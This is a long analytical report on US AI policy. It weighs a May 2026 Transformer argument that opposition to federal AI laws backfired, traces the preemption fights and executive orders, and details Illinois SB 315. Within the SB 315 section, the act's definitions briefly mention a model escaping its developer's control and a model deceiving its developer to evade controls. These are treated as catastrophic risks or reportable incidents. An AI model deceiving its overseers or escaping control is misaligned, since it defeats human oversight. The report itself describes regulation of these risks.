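# Did the campaign against federal AI laws backfire? Transformer's argument of May 2026 and the evidence

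## What did Transformer argue in May 2026?

By the spring of 2026, the US Congress had passed no general law for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. California and New York had passed their own laws, and Illinois was about to pass a stricter one. A loose group of investors, trade associations, political committees and officials had spent the previous year resisting binding rules on AI developers, and some had also tried to get Congress to override the state laws.

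In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the lead article of Transformer's 29 May 2026 edition, Shakeel Hashim argued that the campaign had hurt the people behind it. Two days earlier, the Illinois House had passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of the largest AI developers. Hashim took the bill as a sign that states pass stronger laws when no federal law prevents it, and that those laws make the eventual federal law stricter than one the industry could have had earlier.

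Transformer covers the politics of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes it. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, Coefficient Giving has no say over the choice or content of stories. Hashim, the editor, worked at the Economist and was later head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. In an early post introducing Transformer, Hashim called it "unashamedly opinionated" and wrote that AI needs regulation. The article of 29 May therefore comes from someone who wants regulation to succeed and has a reason to tell its opponents that resistance will hurt them.

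### How Congress can override the states

The argument depends on preemption, the legal term for a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Where Congress has not legislated, states can generally rely on their police power, a broad power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into two main forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. It is implied when courts infer it from the statute's structure and purpose, for instance because federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves states nothing to add, or because nobody could obey both laws at once.

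The most important issue for anyone bargaining over a federal AI law is whether states may go further than Congress did. Some federal laws set only a minimum, often called a floor. The Clean Water Act, for example, overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but permits stronger ones, according to the public-health law group ChangeLab Solutions. Other laws set a ceiling. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and the Supreme Court held that this clause overrode California's extra rules for slaughterhouses, even though the slaughterhouses could have followed both sets.

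A federal law could, for example, only require AI developers to publish their safety plans. The Illinois audits would continue if Congress wrote that law as a minimum but end if Congress wrote it as a ceiling, even though the federal duties on developers would be the same.

A moratorium is a blunter measure that bans states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes the one that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI without putting federal rules in their place. Its supporters later cut its length from ten years to five and added exceptions, but the Senate still voted 99–1 to strike it out. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) looks at how Congress handled earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified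 food, and finds that it does not usually override state law without a federal replacement. The airline deregulation law of 1978 did override state rules while cutting federal ones, but it covered only airlines' rates, routes and services.

The state laws at the centre of Hashim's argument are much narrower than the moratorium aimed at them. They apply to "frontier models", which California, New York and Illinois all define as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, the model must also be general-purpose, and the count includes any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.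 These laws do not cover a company that only uses AI to screen job applicants.

### The argument in four steps

Hashim's article is short, and its reasoning comes down to four claims, each resting on the one before:

1. Opponents of AI regulation kept the federal government from governing AI.
2. The gap left room for states to pass stronger laws.
3. Stronger state laws raise what a federal deal must contain.
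4. Opponents therefore face worse terms than they could have had a year earlier.

Hashim lists three tactics that opponents used to block federal action: disrupting executive orders, trying to pass sweeping preemption, and delaying a federal framework until time ran out. Illinois's SB 315 is the evidence that states acted in the absence of a federal law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had made developers disclose their safety policies, and Illinois added an outside check that developers follow them. Hashim grants that the bill is not very burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, and two weeks earlier Transformer had asked whether OpenAI was changing its stance on AI laws. The bill still supports the argument because Illinois went further than any state before it.

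Transformer's argument depends mostly on its claim about federal deals, which is about bargaining. Hashim's source for the claim is Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that backed all three state bills and that the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed among the sponsors of SB 53. Wisor told Hashim that safety advocates would not accept "a weak deal on federal preemption" and that "they have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books."

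Each side compares an offer with what it gets if there is no federal deal. For the advocates, that is whatever the states have passed. Before SB 315, state laws required published safety policies, so the advocates would have lost little in that respect by accepting a federal law that required much the same and ended state laws. After SB 315, the same trade would mean giving up the audits. Hashim applied this reasoning to Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium, and concluded that the offer now "seems untenable". Audits, Hashim wrote, are "the new table stakes for any federal deal."

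Hashim expects this to happen again. States could accredit auditors, set safety standards or require outside evaluations of models, and each such law would again improve the advocates' fallback. He closes by rebuking "accelerationists", people who want AI development to go faster with few restraints. He writes that if they were wise, they would have seen all this a year ago, because "that may have been the best deal they were ever going to get."

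Wisor's remark deserves some skepticism. It is a safety advocate's public forecast, made during the talks, of what safety advocates will accept. A negotiator in that position would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

State laws also don't bind Congress, so a federal statute with a ceiling would override SB 315 however strict it was. The Illinois act lets developers follow a federal law instead only if that law also requires third-party audits, but Congress could override that clause too. State laws can increase the concessions needed for a federal deal only if people who value those laws can block a bill. In November 2025 they could. By Bullock's count, Republicans would need the votes of seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, the Senate procedure by which a minority can hold up a bill. If a bill could pass without those votes, the advocates' fallback would matter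 much less.

### Two oddities of wording

The headline is more confident than the article. According to the headline, the campaign "is backfiring". In the text, Hashim wrote that the Illinois bill "suggests that strategy may have backfired", and a few paragraphs later called the federal implications "obvious". The headline's claim is more useful to test because later events could show it to be false, while almost nothing could refute "may have backfired".

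The phrase "campaign to stop federal AI laws" is also odd, because one of the tactics Hashim lists is an attempt to pass sweeping preemption, and a statute that preempts state AI rules is itself a federal AI law. The phrase makes sense only if "AI laws" means laws that bind developers. In that sense, the campaign aimed to keep both Congress and the states from imposing binding rules, and by May 2026 it had succeeded with Congress but not with the states. Had the moratorium become law in 2025, Illinois probably could not have enforced SB 315. Any harm to opponents of regulation therefore comes from blocking federal rules without also blocking state ones.

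A campaign backfires when its members end up worse off than if they had never tried, which is a stronger claim than saying it failed to get what it wanted. The claim is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign.

### What would count as evidence

Opponents clearly resisted federal rules, but that doesn't show that their resistance is why none appeared. The strongest evidence would be an executive order or a bill that had the support it needed and then failed after they intervened. There are also some signs that Congress would have stalled anyway. Bullock thought the most likely outcome in late 2025 was no deal, partly because polarisation had made any legislation hard to pass. The same edition of Transformer reported that Obernolte's talks with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, appeared to annoy Democratic leaders, who were pursuing a separate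 partisan approach in the hope of winning back Congress. So opponents of regulation did not cause all of the delay. The Springfield Business Journal reported that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois blamed special interests when he signed SB 315 in July, but this is a Democrat's accusation against a Republican government and is weak evidence about causes.

The lack of a federal law left states free to act. A further claim is that states passed stronger laws *because* the federal government had done nothing, and state officials have often described it this way. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by federal failure. Illinois lawmakers called SB 315 a necessary stopgap, according to the law firm Akerman, and Fortune (2026) interpreted the near-unanimous support for it as both parties filling a vacuum. I would not put much weight on these accounts, because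 a legislator who wanted the bill for other reasons could still use federal inaction to justify it.

Better evidence would be a state that shelved a bill because Congress seemed about to act, or revived one when Congress did not. If states had tried just as hard to pass AI laws before the campaign began, that would count against the claim. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill on extreme AI risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Hashim also mentions in passing that states keep raising the bar "as models get more powerful". If that is why states act, they might have done so whatever opponents did in Washington.

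Fu and Phillips-Robins collected historical cases that point both ways on whether strong state laws lead to strong federal ones. California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only once New York and Pennsylvania were considering rules too. Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967, allowing only California to seek a waiver. This is roughly the pattern Hashim predicts. By contrast, Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state rules and substituted a far weaker federal standard. Bullock saw a hint of the same reaction to Colorado's broad AI act, which had built support for preemption before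 it came into force.

The contents of federal drafts written after May 2026 can test Hashim's argument about SB 315. Drafts that included audits would support it, as would senators refusing to back drafts without audits. A draft that overrode the state laws, offered less than they did and still attracted Democratic votes would be strong evidence against it. The first draft to check came in June, when Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state rules on model development, but only for three years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

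The hardest claim to test is that opponents now face worse terms than they could have had, because it compares two deals and Hashim identifies only one. In the early summer of 2025 the proposal before Congress was the moratorium, which gave safety advocates nothing. Opponents can hardly have rejected a good offer in that vote, and at most they failed to make one. Hashim's case would be stronger with evidence of terms that enough Democrats would have accepted in 2025 and that were lighter than anything available later. Bullock discusses one candidate from that year, the policy writer Dean Ball's proposal for federal transparency rules in exchange for three years' preemption of four kinds of state law, but leaves open whether it could have passed.

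There is a reason to doubt that a deal on mild terms was ever available. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress tends to act after conflicting state laws start to multiply and before they become entrenched. In May 2025 none of the three frontier laws had been enacted, so the industry had little to escape from and Congress had little reason to act quickly. Opponents also gained another year without binding federal rules, and a company might reasonably prefer a somewhat stricter law later to a milder one immediately.

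## How did opponents of AI regulation try to shape federal policy?

Hashim first claims that opponents kept the federal government from governing AI. For most of 2025, they tried to get preemption through Congress, which rejected it in July and again in December. They then got an executive order from the president. In May 2026, some of them tried for the first time to stop a federal measure that other people wanted.

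### The ten-year moratorium

The idea of a moratorium on state AI laws seems to have come from Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024 on the blog of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a report from a newsletter sceptical of the moratorium, traces the idea into President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. House Republicans added the moratorium with little public discussion, and the House passed the bill by one vote in May 2025.

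The House text would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It exempted state laws that helped companies deploy AI. It also exempted general laws, such as those on fraud or road safety, if they treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee memo against the measure, argued that this second exemption would save no law at all, because AI mostly replaces people and so there would be no comparable system. On this reading, a self-driving car could ignore a state speed limit. A court might have read the exemption more broadly, but states would have needed years of lawsuits to find out.

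Republicans chose the budget bill because of reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Every provision must have a real effect on the budget, and the Senate's parliamentarian rules whether it does. A moratorium on state AI laws has no obvious effect on the budget, so in June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to $500 million of new money for broadband. A state that wanted a share would have to comply with the moratorium, and a state that took the money and then broke the terms could also lose its part of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, called the new money "a fig leaf". The parliamentarian allowed the provision, although Vice President JD Vance had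 predicted otherwise.

Under the Senate version, unlike the House one, Illinois could have kept a law like SB 315 by turning down the broadband money. By Obsolete's figures, Montana's broadband allocation equaled 22 percent of its state budget, and New York's equaled 0.3 percent. The threat was therefore strongest in rural Republican states, which pass few AI laws, and weakest in New York, whose legislature passed the RAISE Act that same month.

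Republicans in the states disliked both versions. *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*, on the law blog Inside Privacy, reported that opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Transformer reported that 260 state legislators, half of them Republican, had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Some Republicans objected to special treatment for big technology companies, others to Congress taking power from the states. As early as June 2025, Transformer asked whether lawmakers would come to regret the proposal, given "the new coalitions it's helped build".

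Cruz tried to save the measure in the last days of June by bargaining with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on child safety and on AI imitations of musicians. They agreed on the five-year version, which exempted such laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then decided that the wording would not protect those laws, withdrew from the deal, and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment at 4:24 a.m., according to its press gallery's log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against the amendment.

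The moratorium had more support than that count suggests. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported that Cruz joined the vote to delete the provision after the deal collapsed, and said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived a few hours earlier. Republican leaders could not lose another vote, since the budget bill itself passed 51–50 with Vance breaking the tie.

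Both senators who led the move to strike the moratorium were open to federal legislation. Blackburn said in a statement printed in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote* that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. So the moratorium failed partly because its supporters offered no federal rules in exchange. Obernolte, one of its main backers in the House, had seen the problem in February 2025, when he told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

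### The defence bill and the December order

In the autumn, supporters of preemption tried again, this time seeking a provision in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as one it has to pass. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the push with the support of Republican leaders in Congress, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. The provision would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harm from their AI products. Some drafts would have replaced those efforts with narrow federal standards, which was more than the moratorium had offered.

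This time there was no vote. Members of the armed services committees in both chambers resisted the addition, and on 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, MacKenzie said in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that the proposal had mobilised a coalition of parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers. The group fought the measure, so it has a reason to credit the public, and resistance from the committees negotiating the text may have been enough to stop it. But Republican governors were again among the critics. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that Ron DeSantis of Florida called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech".

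On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot override a state law by executive order, so this one relied on lawsuits and withholding federal funds. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, the order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge burdensome state laws in court. It directed the commerce secretary to list the states that had such laws and declare them ineligible for federal broadband funds, and other agencies to look for more grants they could withhold. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider its own rule requiring AI developers to give regulators standard information about their models.

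Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already directed agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded money (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *What's Next for State AI Regulation*). The broadband threat was serious because states were going to have about $21 billion left over after building their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*, and a draft of the order would have let the administration withhold that money. The order didn't need a vote in Congress, but every state law stayed in force unless a judge blocked it or the state gave way.

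The order also directed the president's AI and science advisers to draft a national law. The law was to override state AI rules that conflicted with federal policy but leave alone state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The White House followed with its legislative framework in March 2026. The exemption for child safety partly met Blackburn's complaint from the previous summer, but the framework was only a request to Congress, which had not enacted it when Hashim wrote in May. The administration still needed votes from people who wanted something in return for giving up the state laws, the same problem that had defeated it twice.

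### The fight over the frontier-model order

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding ways to break into software, made his officials reconsider. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described them reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea they had once mocked.

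Officials disagreed about how to test AI models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, quickly distanced the administration from the idea, and Hassett retreated, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Officials also fought over which agency should do the testing. The Commerce Department already tested models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the intelligence agencies wanted the job.

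The resulting draft was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), which examines a leaked copy, found that most of it dealt with the government's own defences against hacking. One section directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for AI developers. A developer could ask whether its new model was a "covered frontier model", and the National Security Agency would decide using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected companies could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

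Trump was due to sign on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May, with technology executives attending. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The best-supported account of why Trump pulled the order involves David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still had influence with Trump. For *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) spoke to a senior White House official and two other people familiar with the events. Sacks had joined a review of the order that week, and officials thought he would support it. He began raising objections on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he called Trump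 without telling anyone and, in the official's words, "derailed it". Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* relays a second, similar report, in which Sacks told the drafters he could accept the order but wanted a shorter window.

The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* said that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House against signing the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff. Musk called the story false and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed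 Trump's AI order?* (2026). Musk and Meta had a reason to deny involvement, but their accusers are unnamed, and some may have wanted someone to blame.

There were other reasons for the delay too. Four people told Cai and colleagues that it was partly because several chief executives could not come at short notice. One of Axios' sources thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", which would mean the lobbyists were pressing someone who already agreed with them.

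Sacks objected that companies would treat the scheme's voluntary government review as a licence they needed, that releases would slow down, and that a later president could make the scheme compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, and Cai and colleagues both report versions of this argument. Sacks also told Trump that the order was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating. An official who supported the order cited much the same fact in its defence, telling Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the scheme, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*.

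Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a developer who waited 90 days would ship later than one who did not, and that officials could use their say over early access to favour some companies. They still favoured the order because they expected that, without it, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and the White House would write rules in a panic after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack. Like Hashim, whose article appeared three days after theirs, they warned opponents that they were hurting themselves, but they expected an accident, rather than the states, to bring on the harsher rules.

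Wiles revived the order within two weeks, working with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that models were only getting more powerful and that it could not put off a decision forever. Trump agreed on Monday 1 June after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed the order the next day.

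The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, differs little from the May draft except in how long the government may have a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The order allows up to 30 days, though some in the industry had asked for 14. It keeps the draft's clause against licensing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found one other notable change, a consulting role for the commerce secretary.

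This is the clearest case of opponents disrupting a federal measure, but it only weakly supports Hashim's claim. They delayed the order by twelve days and cut the testing window by two thirds. Trump signed it four days after Hashim's article appeared. Even the original draft imposed no duty on any developer and dealt mainly with hacking, so it could not have overridden a state law or substituted for one. Illinois could have required audits just as freely if Trump had signed the order on 21 May.

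Federal policy remained voluntary in the year's other main decisions. The administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for AI developers, but the order stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). On 29 September, Trump and a group of company leaders signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of AI systems. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the pledge at a state dinner the week before.

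### The case for a single national standard

The opponents' main complaint was having to follow fifty sets of rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine us figuring out how to comply" with them. When the Senate removed the moratorium, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI.

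The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), added that this burden falls hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford the lawyers that large companies can. Its preamble also objects that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. It cites Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says might force a model to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. It further objects that states sometimes regulate business outside their own borders, a power the Constitution leaves largely to Congress.

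Critics replied that the laws differ without contradicting each other. Obsolete's writer asked supporters of the moratorium to name two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time, and none did. A company can obey both Colorado's requirement to keep hiring data and California's law letting people have their data deleted, because California's law makes an exception for records that another law requires. Companies usually follow the strictest rule that applies to them.

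That reply addresses only part of the complaint. Laws can be expensive to follow even when they don't contradict each other, and if everyone follows the strictest rule, one state legislature is setting policy for the whole country, which is what the opponents object to. Their case is strongest against laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. It is much weaker against the frontier laws in Hashim's article, because those laws share a computing threshold and the revenue floor for the Illinois audits would exempt nearly all start-ups.

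The argument about China is harder to assess. Trump wrote in December that America was ahead of every country but that this "won't last long" if fifty states had a say. Obsolete answered that China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States and had still closed most of the gap. That is a fair reply to the claim that any regulation loses the race, but it is less convincing against Sacks's objection to the May draft. If the American lead is only months, a 90-day wait before release could use up much of it. The draft was voluntary, however, so a company in a hurry could have declined to take part.

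### Was it one campaign?

The companies asked for different things. Early in 2025 the administration invited comments on its AI plans, and Obsolete compared the replies. OpenAI wanted preemption of state laws and a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google wanted a unified national framework focused on security, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal law to stop states from restricting how developers build models. TechNet, a trade group, asked for a moratorium on state frontier-model laws until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

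The moratorium went further than most of this, and a technology lobbyist told Obsolete that it was a "fluke" from Andreessen Horowitz, not the big companies. The lobbyist said the big companies all wanted it but had worried that such a blunt request would look greedy. They supported the provision once it was in the budget bill, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic was the exception, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" without a plan for federal rules.

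By May 2026 the companies' positions had diverged further. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the order that Sacks opposed. OpenAI was also seeking state laws, and Semafor's sources said the White House had given it permission, five months after Trump had threatened to sue states over their AI laws. Musk had supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, so he is an unlikely member of any campaign against AI rules, regardless of what he said to Trump that week. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, relaying Politico, described a White House split into three camps: one around Sacks, another around Pete Hegseth that wanted tighter controls on models like Mythos, and a third around Bessent and Wiles that wanted the voluntary scheme.

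Sacks comes closest to linking these efforts. He backed the moratorium, led the push on the defence bill, was Trump's AI adviser when Trump signed the December order, and got the May order postponed. Meta supported preemption in both rounds in Congress and, if the reports are right, helped get the May order postponed. This smaller group's efforts can fairly be called a campaign. The wider industry also wanted to stop the states from regulating AI, but it disagreed with this group about what should come afterwards.

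How much an opponent of regulation had lost by May 2026 depends on what that opponent wanted. A company that wanted one light national standard had neither that standard nor relief from state laws, while an investor who wanted no binding rules at all had lost only in the states.

Opponents of regulation can be blamed for only part of the gap in federal AI law. Democrats and Republican defenders of state power stopped both attempts at preemption in Congress. Opponents of regulation did not, in either fight, defeat a bill that put binding duties on AI developers and had the votes to pass. But they asked for preemption while offering little or nothing in place of state laws, which made it easy for senators like Blackburn to refuse. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is harsher. He says companies tell states to leave a subject to Congress and then make it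 impossible for Congress to act. Wiener was defending his own bill, but he could point to California's 2018 privacy law, which passed despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws. Six years later, Congress still had not passed a national privacy law.

The moratorium may have hurt the industry in a way that Hashim's article leaves out. National Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi helped kill SB 1047 in 2024. A political consultant who advised groups opposed to the moratorium told Obsolete that the companies had made such help harder to get, because by June 2025 a Democrat who spoke against a state AI bill would seem to be siding with Cruz and Trump. Supporters of New York's RAISE Act had feared that the state's two Democratic senators would press Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, but neither had taken a position by the end of June.

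## What does Illinois SB 315 require?

Hashim's argument that states go further without a federal law rests on SB 315. The act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. No part of the act was in force by early December 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the plans and audits start a year later. If Congress overrode the act in 2027, it would cancel the audits before any had taken place.

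### Which companies and dangers it covers

The act applies to any person or company that trains or starts to train a frontier model. Its heavier duties, including the audits, apply to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Nearly all the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. A frontier model must be able to contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

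- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition would exclude a chatbot that harmed many teenagers one at a time, as well as a model that repeated dangerous information already publicly available in much the same form.

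### What developers must do

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. Each developer chooses its own tests and danger levels. It must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

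Transparency reports are required earlier, from January 2027. A frontier developer of any size must publish one when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. In addition, they must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

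A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only once someone has been hurt or killed. For example, if a thief copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury or death. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

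The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a serious danger or a violation, and may not use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

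Only the attorney general can sue over violations. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. The emergency management agency separately collects fees from large developers and can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of their ownership and contact details.

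SB 315 also bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this among the act's distinctive features. State lawmakers thus preempted local governments, but unlike the moratorium's supporters, they supplied rules of their own.

### The annual audit

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor needs no licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm that brought in such experts might qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer chooses the auditor, and the act does not stop it from choosing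 a different one after a critical report.

The audit covers only "this Section", meaning the part of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor would not have to check whether a developer met the 72-hour deadline unless the developer had promised to meet it in its own framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act's obligations.

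The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

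Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, suggests how much developers could remove. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material, a right the Illinois act does not give auditors. METR's review was voluntary and was not a compliance audit, but an Illinois auditor's published report could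 similarly give readers a conclusion they have little means of checking.

### A skipped test and a weak promise

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue publishes a framework in January 2028. In it, the company promises that before every release, outside biologists will test whether the new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. In September a rival releases a better model, and the company rushes out its own without the test.

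When it releases the model, the company must publish a transparency report that includes outside evaluators' role. If the company claims that the biologists tested the model, it breaks the act's ban on materially false statements. If it admits that they did not, the attorney general can read this on the company's website and sue without waiting for an audit. An employee who works on these risks could also report the missing test, and the company could not lawfully punish them for it.

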